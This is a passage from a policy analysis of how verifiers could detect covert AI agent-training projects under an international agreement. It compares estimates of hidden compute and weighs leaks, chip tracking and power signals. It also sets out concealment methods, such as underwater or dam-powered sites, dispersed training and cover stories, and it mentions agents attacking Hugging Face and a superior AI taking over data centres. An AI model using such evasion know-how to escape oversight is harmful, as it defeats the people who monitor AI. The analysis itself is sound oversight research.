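Limiting chips, as the Iranian agreement limited centrifuges, would do little to slow a breakout unless the limits were very low. To stretch 10²³ operations over a year, a rule would have to hold each developer to eight H100s, and nobody could run a popular coding assistant on those. Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* gives an example with caps of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running one. A cluster running at the second cap would need almost four months to reach the training cap, but it could do 10²³ operations in 17 minutes.

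Verifiers could instead have developers switch off the chips that their declared work doesn't need, and check that the chips stay off. Iran similarly took about 13,000 centrifuges out of use and stored them under the IAEA's watch. With 9,000 of 10,000 chips off, the seven-hour run would take three days, and an attempt to restart the others would be a warning. Permitted developers would lose the spare capacity they use for busy periods, new products and large experiments.

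Limiting the speed of connections between chips would hinder ordinary training but have little effect on serving models to customers. It would hinder agentic training less than ordinary training, because the chips that generate attempts can work separately.

A limit on stored training tasks would lengthen the preparation time, which may be the longest part of a breakout, but it would have to be very low because Surge's office run used only 363 tasks. Unlike uranium, which inspectors can weigh, a few hundred tasks could be copied onto a small drive and never declared. The limit would also restrict people with good reasons to keep such tasks, including safety testers checking whether a supposed tool can act as a general agent.

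Continuous monitoring would leave permitted work mostly alone. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. This is an advocate's figure, and it leaves out the privacy and trade secrets that customers and companies would lose. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that enforcement gets more expensive as the computing needed for a violation falls, because more actors become able to commit one. If an agent needs only 10²³ operations, a verifier would have to watch every company with a few hundred chips.

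Monitoring also has to lead to action in time. Koopmanschap and Barten list licences built into a chip's firmware, which could stop the chip when they expired. A week-long licence would not interrupt a seven-hour run. An hour-long licence would, but a fault in the licensing system could then shut down a hospital's scan reader as well as the violator's chips. A violator who finished the run could copy the agent to other machines, so switching off the original chips afterwards would not undo the breakout.

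## Estimates of how much computing could be hidden

Meters and licences work only on chips that the verifier knows about. Three groups have published estimates of how many chips the verifier might miss, ranging from 10,000 to about 3 million H100-equivalents. The estimates differ mostly because the groups counted different things at different times.

### What a building shows from outside

Koopmanschap and Barten asked how small a data centre must be for outsiders not to recognise it. A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so outsiders can recognise it mainly by its cooling equipment and power use. Both look more ordinary at smaller sites.

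| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Much like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Small air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units |

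Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those larger than 18,500 square metres have cooling towers, but only 3% of smaller ones do. Cooling towers are therefore a reason to examine a small building. However, the United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, so well over 150,000 small ones have towers, and an analyst would need the towers' size and layout to pick out a data centre.

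The evidence that satellites can detect large data centres comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, released in 2025. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four of the smaller ones, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true detection limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many large sites the sample included. If there were 20, the classifier's true miss rate for such sites could still be up to 14%. They acknowledge that their threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents is based on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

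Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures and can take them from the side, but they too photograph only the outside of a building. A state can also close its airspace to them.

Electricity records show which customers draw a large, steady load day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. An inspectorate could visit that many, since the IAEA has roughly 1,300 nuclear sites under safeguards. But the same source estimates that there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses draw about as much power as the smallest of these. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The American government has counted 137 cryptocurrency mines, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. A violator could avoid the records altogether by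 generating its own power.

The owners of Clymer's sites were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that when an owner does try, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. Their conclusion is a caution, because they didn't test any method of concealment.

The amount of computing that satellites could miss will also grow, because the detection threshold is a limit on power and each unit of computing will need less power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a data centre in Nebraska with about 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts each. Epoch expects it to have 904,000 on 395 megawatts by late 2028, or 0.44 kilowatts each. At these rates, a 10-megawatt building, which satellites can only just detect, would hold about 8,400 H100-equivalents now and about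 23,000 in late 2028, nearly three times as many.

### How many chips outsiders can trace

Epoch AI, a research institute that maps AI infrastructure, combines satellite images with building permits and company documents. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it has located 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) presented an earlier dataset of more than 500 machines, which covered an estimated 10 to 20% of such systems. Both projects relied on public information and concentrated on large sites rather than searching for hidden ones, so their low coverage is less alarming than it may seem.

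404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's caveats that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing. Finding a building may also not show who uses it. Epoch calls even Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site speculative. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats images as additional evidence to use alongside existing lists of data centres, which vary in completeness and accuracy.

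Sales records account for more of the chips, and Epoch has used them to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They take that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

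The limit overstates what one violator is likely to hold, because most chips with no known owner are probably doing lawful work for companies that nobody has listed, and it is very unlikely that one violator holds them all. It also leaves out chips that known owners could hide. About 12.7 million chips have a known owner but are not at any site that Epoch has mapped. If their owners moved 1% of them to secret locations, 127,000 chips would be hidden with no change in the ownership records.

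### Plan A's figures and MIRI's guess

The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators would locate 98.5% of existing chips. It published the estimate in July 2026 with *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that aims to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, most chips sit in enormous data centres that are hard to hide. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

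The group also estimated how much computing China could divert before the United States had unambiguous evidence of a violation, assuming China began a competent effort one year before an agreement and the United States carried out the plan's policies well. It estimated with 80% confidence that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing. American officials might have strong suspicions well before they had unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which doesn't account for the chance that the project is discovered later. In the branch of the scenario with a covert project, the group gave the project about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Its members had different intuitions about this part of the work and say they remain very uncertain.

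One member of the team behind MIRI's draft treaty guessed that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but said that nobody knows. He was thinking of chips hidden before the agreement and gaming chips bought in bulk and modified for AI, although he thought the second method would be easy to detect.

The table converts the figures to a common scale. The shares for Koopmanschap and Barten and for MIRI are calculated by counting each of today's 20.2 million chips as one H100-equivalent, a crude approximation. Those for the AI Futures Project are based on the roughly 200 million H100-equivalents in its scenario at the start of 2029. The last column is based on 100 days of training at 40% of an H100's full speed.

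| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Share of world stock | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten, single sites they can't rule out | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.05 to 0.5% | 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Koopmanschap and Barten, rough upper limit | 1 million | 5% | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| MIRI, all unmonitored chips | 10,000 to 500,000 | 0.05 to 2.5% | 3 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁷ |
| AI Futures, project in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% | 2 × 10²⁷ |
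| AI Futures, 80% interval for China | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 0.1 to 1.4% | 7 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ |
| AI Futures, median | 1.5 million | 0.75% | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| AI Futures, all chips not located | 3 million | 1.5% | 10²⁸ |

The estimated number of operations may be too low. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* calculates that 27 million H100-equivalents could do 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days, about three times as many per chip as that estimate implies.

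The MIRI and AI Futures Project estimates differ mostly because they apply to different dates. If China could divert 0.1 to 1.4% of today's chips, it could hide 20,000 to 280,000, which is within MIRI's range. Hiding the AI Futures median of 1.5 million would be practically impossible today. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the whole country's AI computing at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, so China would have to hide more than half of it. The author admits to a good deal of guesswork, but a separate estimate based on supply gave nearly the same total.

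The groups also assume that verifiers get different amounts of help. Koopmanschap and Barten's upper limit starts from what outsiders can learn from public sources, whereas the AI Futures Project assumes that two governments open their chip makers' records to each other. In the first case about a fifth of the world's chips have no known owner, and in the second only 1.5% are missing. If the 1.5% figure is right, the difference roughly shows how much an agreement would add, but no one has tried such an agreement. A verifier could test part of the 1.5% estimate now by asking Nvidia for the records of a few thousand randomly chosen chips and seeing how many of the chips she can find.

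Grunewald and Fist's median estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, about 0.7% of today's world stock. That share is close to the AI Futures median, though the smugglers were evading export controls rather than a treaty with inspectors.

### What a hidden stock could achieve

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research, so a covert project with 500,000 has 1/200 as much computing as its lawful rivals. The group therefore expects the covert project to fall far behind. According to Astral Codex Ten, even a country with all of the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage over others. A reader's comment quotes the group as giving a covert project less than a 10% chance of victory in this scenario, which would require it both to stay undetected and to progress fast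 enough. The group concludes that cheating wouldn't be worth the trouble.

The same reader replies that China might be content just to slow America down, and could then sign the agreement, run a covert project anyway and gain even if the project failed. This is a good objection to the conclusion, though not to the 10% figure. The same is true in the inspection game described earlier, where a developer who expects little punishment will accept a small chance of success.

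Another objection is that a small project might find a much more efficient kind of AI. Some researchers think a human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly what one H100 can do, though this estimate is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. By that measure, 1.5 million H100s would be ample, and the project would lack only the right algorithm. The reply in the discussion of the plan under Zvi Mowshowitz's post was that sudden improvements like this, using far less computing than the leading companies do, have been rare. That is true, but the argument is weaker over a decade than over a year.

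The advantage a hidden stock of chips gives its owner also depends on how many chips everyone else has. Under Plan A, 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage against hundreds of millions of lawful ones. If governments instead dismantled the chip industry, as some people would prefer, the same 100,000 might be the largest AI cluster in the world. Defenders of dismantling reply that spies would probably find the project, and that its owner would still have to build factories and weapons in plain view. They add that a superior AI would be more dangerous under Plan A, where it could take over existing data centres and robots. Neither side has much evidence, and which side is right partly depends on whether a strong AI needs a lot of hardware to do harm.

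MIRI's team is cautiously optimistic that the number of unmonitored chips would be too low to be a major concern. It also notes that chips wear out, so a hidden stock will shrink if its owner can't replenish it. If 10% failed each year, 500,000 chips would fall to about 174,000 after ten years. The team knows of no good estimate of the real failure rate, and a violator could repair some chips. It has also considered letting an international body run a closely supervised project with as many chips as a violator might have, to learn what the violator could achieve. The member who described this idea had mixed feelings, since the project might produce the dangerous system that the treaty was meant to prevent.

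All these judgements concern superintelligence or a decisive lead over other countries. A covert project under a tool-only rule may want only a useful general agent, which takes far less computing. The 10,000 chips at the bottom of MIRI's range are enough for the seven-hour breakout described earlier. If a verifier located 99.9% of today's chips, the 20,000 missed chips could do 300 runs the size of Surge AI's at once. Finding chips is a reasonable way to prevent a secret superintelligence project, but it probably can't prevent a secret agent project that starts from a lawful model.

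### Under water and underground

A violator who needs many thousands of chips might put them underwater, where seawater removes heat without cooling towers that satellites could see. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed steel container with 864 servers off the Orkney islands in Scotland for two years. The company reported that the servers failed at one eighth of the rate of similar ones on land, which matters because servers on the seabed can't be repaired. But the container drew only about 240 kilowatts, enough for about 200 H100s, so a 10-megawatt site would need about 40 of them. Microsoft has since said that it isn't building any more. The Chinese company Highlander has built an underwater data centre off Shanghai with a planned capacity of 24 megawatts, which would hold about 20,000 H100-equivalents at the Omaha site's present efficiency.

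These projects were public, but a secret one could be exposed by the same kinds of traces. Installing such a container takes a crane ship and a port. Power and data cables have to come ashore somewhere, and a sonar survey of the seabed could reveal a row of steel cylinders. Highlander draws most of its power from an offshore wind farm, which would keep the load out of a utility's records, but a wind farm is easy to see. The owner would also have to raise the container to replace worn-out chips.

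Underground sites are more practical at large scale. Lefdal, a former mine in Norway, is now a commercial data centre cooled with water from a fjord. *AI 2040* describes a hypothetical covert Chinese project beneath a hydroelectric dam, where the dam would supply power without the public grid and the river would carry away the heat. At the efficiency Epoch expects in 2028, 500,000 H100-equivalents would give off about 220 megawatts. That would warm a river flowing at 1,000 cubic metres a second by about a twentieth of a degree, far less than the weather does. A verifier would do better to compare the water passing through the dam with the electricity sent to customers than to look for warming, since the electricity would be about 220 megawatts less than the water flow implies.

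Koopmanschap and Barten note that seismic sensors can pick up underground machinery only from close by, so they can confirm a suspected site but can't be used to search a whole country. The machinery's owners may also damp its vibration. Construction is harder to disguise, because the builders have to remove a great deal of rock and bring in heavy equipment. Western intelligence services found Iran's Fordow enrichment plant, built inside a mountain near Qom, while it was still under construction, though this is only one case. The American, British and French leaders announced the discovery in September 2009, more than two years before the plant began enriching uranium.

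Cost would be a problem for any large site. Epoch puts the cost of the Omaha data centre at $9 billion, or about $45,000 per H100-equivalent, and its forecast for 2028 works out at about $17,000. A hidden site with 500,000 H100-equivalents would therefore cost roughly $8 billion to $23 billion, not counting any tunnelling. A large government could hide that spending in a defence budget, while a company would have to hide it from its auditors.

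### Many small sites

The third way to escape notice is to spread the chips out. A hundred containers with 100 H100s each would hold 10,000 in total, and no single container would look unusual from above or on an electricity bill. This slows ordinary training, because the chips have to exchange results over slow connections. Researchers have reduced this problem by having each site train alone for a while before the sites combine their results. In late 2024 the American company Prime Intellect used this method to train a model with 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. It reported that the chips spent 83% of their time calculating, compared with 96% when all of them were in the United States.

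This was a small model, and the difficulty grows with size. For a model with a trillion parameters, each site would have to send about a terabyte at every exchange, at one byte per parameter. That takes more than two hours on a connection of one gigabit a second. Dispersed training also creates a signal that a single large site lacks, because the project has to send the training cluster's distinctive traffic between buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this traffic normally stays on the cluster's internal network, where outsiders can't see it.

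Agentic training is better suited to dispersal, because most of its chips can work separately. Prime Intellect showed this in 2025 when it trained a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, while volunteers around the world generated the attempts the model learned from. A project could cut the network traffic further by training only a small add-on to the model, as Surge did. MIRI's draft treaty would leave 16-chip clusters unmonitored, and four of them would equal Surge's cluster, although pooling them would break the treaty's rules.

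Each additional site increases the risk of discovery, because it needs a lease, a power contract, deliveries and someone to fix broken machines. If each of 100 sites had an independent 1% chance of discovery in a year, the chance that at least one was found would be 63% in the first year and 95% within three. Finding one might also lead investigators to the others through payments, shared staff or the traffic between them. With four sites at the same rate, the chance over three years is about 11%, so dispersal protects a small agent project much better than a large one.

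## Which signals are hardest to suppress

A verifier with a limited budget has to choose which traces to look for. The best are those a violator can't easily remove and honest companies seldom leave. Four questions help to find them:

- Is the trace physically unavoidable? A working chip always gives off heat, whereas a researcher can simply stop publishing.
- Who holds the record? A violator can edit his own logs, but not a supplier's invoices or a former employee's memory.
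- What does suppressing it cost, in money, time or worse results?
- How often does innocent work produce it? A verifier learns little from a trace that most honest companies also leave, however hard it is to hide.

The answers below are rough judgements from the cases and experiments described so far.

| Signal | Physically unavoidable? | Who holds the record | Cost of suppressing it | How often innocent work produces it |
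|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | Yes, unless the project uses chips its owner already has | Chip makers, foundries, resellers | A few thousand dollars for a shell company, much more for a very large order | Constantly, but few chips have no known owner |
| Electricity and heat | Yes | Utilities, satellite operators, the verifier's own meter | Little below 1 megawatt; perhaps a private power supply above 10 | Very often for small loads |
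| Construction | Only for a new site | Builders, permit offices, satellite archives | Nothing in an existing building; a great deal underground | Often |
| Training rhythm | No, and reinforcement learning may barely show it | The verifier's own meter | About 93% more computing for ordinary training | In about 1% of simulated serving traces, more with other regular loads |
| Task data and environments | Yes, in some form | The developer and any outside supplier | Writing the tasks in-house | At every company that trains a coding assistant |
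| Staff | Yes, for now | The staff, former employers, people who turned down offers | Vetting and slower work | People change jobs constantly but seldom describe secret projects that don't exist |
| Publications | No | Journals and readers | Almost nothing | Often, now that companies delay papers |
| Capabilities that show in use | Only if the agents act outside the project | Victims, customers, owners of other systems | Giving up all outside use | Often, while lawful agents keep running |

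No signal is both hard to suppress and informative about a project's purpose. All computing produces heat and the other traces that nobody can avoid. Task data would show much more about a project's purpose, but most of it is in the developer's own files.

Kimpson and colleagues point out that hidden work can only add to a site's electricity use, so a verifier only has to look for totals that are too high. To hide work, an operator has to run it very efficiently or exploit uncertainty about how much electricity the declared work needs. This check helps only at sites where the verifier has a meter.

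Chip records cover sites an inspector doesn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten note that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory in advanced AI chips, that TSMC dominates the final packaging, and that ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Several firms therefore have a record of a chip before its first buyer does. As the computing needed for a violation falls, they expect chip tracking to keep working after the search for hidden sites has failed.

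Chips are much harder to trace after their first sale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and press reports of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the true total is 660,000, so more than half may have left no public evidence. A treaty that tracked every chip from the factory should detect more smuggling, but nobody has tried one.

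### How published assessments compare

Three studies have compared verification methods, though none ranks them strictly. Wasil and colleagues group their ten methods by the access each requires and, for those that need no consent, describe how each could be evaded. A violator could evade financial monitoring by using shell companies, customs data analysis by using old or home-made chips, and whistleblowers by keeping its staff very small. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising because heat is hard to mask. That is probably right for large sites, but the cooling of a 100-chip data centre looks like an ordinary building's.

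Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than search for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to train one model across many sites. They also think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, since employees can report on almost any kind of violation. The table above is broadly consistent with these views.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more cautious about relying on people and lists the effectiveness of both whistleblowers and interviews as unclear. It expects security features inside chips to eventually leave the smallest margin of error, once engineers have solved some hard problems, and treats satellite images as a less robust supplement. It differs from the table partly because it considers projects that use thousands of chips for months, whereas Surge AI trained an office agent on 64 chips. Most of the technical methods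 could miss a violation that small, which would leave the verifier more dependent on people even if they are unreliable.

### What exposed the known programmes

| Programme | What exposed it | How long it stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | A laboratory director defected | About 16 years |
| Al Hakam | Inspectors added up purchases of growth media | Four years of inspections |
| Iran's Physics Research Centre | An opposition group named the site, and a foreign government supplied documents | About 15 years |
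| Project Azorian | A burglary, a police inquiry and press leaks | Just over 4 years |
| Khan's sales to Libya | Informants inside the network | About 6 years |
| Volkswagen's defeat device | Outside engineers measured exhaust on the road, and later an employee talked | About 9½ years |
| Uber's Greyball in Portland | Current and former employees told a newspaper | Just over 2 years |
| Soviet missiles in Cuba | A spy plane photographed the sites | About 3 months |

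People exposed five of the eight cases, either directly or through papers they leaked or stole. Trade records exposed Al Hakam, and outside observation exposed Volkswagen and the missiles. Suppliers' records also helped in the Khan case, but only after informants had led officials to the ship.

These eight cases leave out every programme that stayed secret, but they suggest that it can take a long time for someone to talk. Four of the five programmes that people exposed lasted more than four years, far longer than an agent project would need.

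### How likely a leak is

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. The physicist assumed that each person who knows it has the same small chance p of exposing it in any year, deliberately or by accident. If N people know, the chance that at least one of them does so in a year is

q = 1 − (1 − p)^N,

and the chance that the secret is out after t years is

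L = 1 − e^(−q × t).

Grimes estimated p, the chance per person per year of a leak, from three scandals. These were the National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance programme PRISM, which Edward Snowden revealed, the Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated, and misleading forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. PRISM lasted about six years and the NSA employed about 30,000 people, which gives a p of about 4 in a million. Tuskegee gives nearly the same figure. The FBI laboratory had 500 staff and its scandal also lasted about six years, which gives 245 in a million.

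If 200 people know about a covert agent project, q is about 4.8% per year at the FBI rate, so the chance of exposure within five years is 1 − e^(−0.24), or 21%. The table shows the same calculation for other groups.

| People who know | PRISM rate, 5 years | PRISM rate, 10 years | FBI rate, 5 years | FBI rate, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 5% | 9% |
| 200 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 21% | 38% |
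| 1,000 | 2% | 4% | 66% | 89% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 18% | 97% | Over 99% |

Only people who know a project's real purpose count toward the leak risk. In the earlier example, where 40 of the project's 200 people knew, even the FBI rate gives only a 5% chance of a leak in five years.

Grimes's original formula was wrong for groups whose size changes. It multiplied the elapsed time by the risk for the current number of people, as though the group had always been that size. Robbins (2017) explains in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that this made Grimes's curves for the probability of exposure fall as conspirators died, although a secret that is out can't become secret again. Grimes fixed this in his *Correction* (2016) by adding up the risk over time, which didn't change the results for groups of constant size.

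The correction matters for a project with staff turnover, because people who leave still know the secret. If 40 of the 200 leave each year and are replaced, 400 people will have known it after five years. At the FBI rate, the corrected formula gives a 30% chance of exposure by then, compared with 37% under the original.

The estimates of p are a more serious weakness. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) objects that Grimes used only secrets that came out, which makes p too high. Grimes also counted every employee as a conspirator, which lowers the estimate. If only 300 people at the NSA knew about PRISM, the estimate from that case would be 100 times higher. Grimes acknowledged both problems and expected the true rate to be higher for most conspiracies. Neither he nor Hagen can show which error is larger.

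Leak rates differ even more across known cases than across Grimes's three, and no single rate can describe both Uber and Volkswagen. At least 50 people at Uber knew about Greyball, and it came out within about three years. From this, Grimes's method gives a leak rate of about 0.5% per person a year, roughly 20 times the FBI figure. If 50 people at Volkswagen also knew about the defeat device, which is a guess, Uber's rate would have given an 88% chance of a leak before August 2015, but the statement of facts records no employee telling a regulator until then.

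The incentives of the people involved may explain much of the difference. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* draws on the philosopher Charles Pigden, who calls a conspiracy "defectible" when its members would lose little and gain a lot by defecting. A verifier can influence both the losses and the gains. Wasil and colleagues describe an American programme that pays people who report securities fraud 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who reported the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million. If rewards like these raised the FBI rate tenfold, the chance that one of 40 people would expose a project within five years would rise from 5% to 37%.

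A government hiding its own project can stop its staff from contacting anyone, so Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview employees in person. The list may be short. A member of MIRI's team guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped frontier work, algorithmic progress would fall to about a third of its present rate. But a covert project that followed published methods might not need any of those researchers.

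A verifier also has to believe the person who comes forward. Hagen notes that confessions and leaks often fail to convince anyone. The CIA, for example, discounted accurate reports about the missiles in Cuba because it distrusted the exile groups that supplied them. An employee who brings documents, or names a supplier whose invoices an inspector can check, is much harder to dismiss.

### Combining signals

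Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that a company hides an agent project, which is odds of 1 to 19. She then finds three signals. The company has bought more chips than its products seem to need, has hired specialists in agents, and has ordered office tasks from an outside supplier. With invented likelihood ratios of 3, 4 and 2, and assuming the signals are independent, the odds become

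3 × 4 × 2 = 24 to 19,

or a chance of about 56%. That might be enough to justify an inspection.

The company then explains that it is extending its coding assistant to handle documents, and shows her a product plan. An honest company with that plan would also hire the specialists and order the tasks. If the plan fully accounts for both signals, their likelihood ratios fall to 1, the odds fall to 3 to 19, and the chance is about 14%. If instead the two signals always occur together, she should count only the stronger one, which gives odds of 12 to 19, or a chance of about 39%.

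A good cover story works mainly by removing the independence between signals. If a single lawful activity would produce all of them, the violator doesn't have to hide each one. The regulator has to estimate how likely each signal would be if the cover story were true, not how likely it is at an average company.

Using several kinds of verification doesn't solve this by itself. A company that really trains a coding assistant could truthfully cite that work to explain its power use and chip count, and to satisfy most of its staff. Koopmanschap and Barten expect independent methods to raise the chance of detection, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes its six layers as largely independent, but they are independent in the sense that tampering with a power meter doesn't also silence a whistleblower.

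The regulator learns more from evidence that the cover story doesn't predict. If the product plan is real, the company should have a team preparing to sell the document features, customers trying them, and a model that improves at the tasks in the plan. Their absence isn't proof of deception, because companies cancel products, but the violator would have to build part of a real product to supply them.

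### Evidence that a project concerns agents

Most of the signals that are hardest to suppress show only that someone is hiding a computing project. Missing chips, an unexplained power load or a tunnel under a dam could belong to a secret chatbot, a weapons simulation or a cryptocurrency mine. If all three of the regulator's signals had been of this kind, she would be 56% sure only that the company was hiding something. If a third of hidden AI projects involved agents, which is also an invented figure, she would be 19% sure that this one did.

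The evidence that would show whether a developer is training a prohibited agent is weaker, because the violator controls more of it and lawful work closely resembles prohibited work. MIRI's draft treaty includes a check that would come close to collecting this evidence. Developers would report any training run above 10²² operations, along with all its code, and inspectors would check that the code used only approved methods. Surge's 64 chips could do that many operations in four or five days, so the rule would cover a good deal of agentic training. But a tool-only rule that permits coding assistants would have to approve reinforcement learning in a sandbox, and Surge trained its office agent with the same algorithm as its coding agent, so inspectors would also need to read the training tasks.

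Outsiders hold three kinds of evidence about agents. Suppliers keep copies of the tasks they wrote, former staff remember what the system was for, and people whose computers an agent has used may have logs of what it did. These logs can be the most direct evidence that a system acts on its own, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did. But the logs may not identify the owner, and outsiders will have none if the owner keeps the agent on his own machines.
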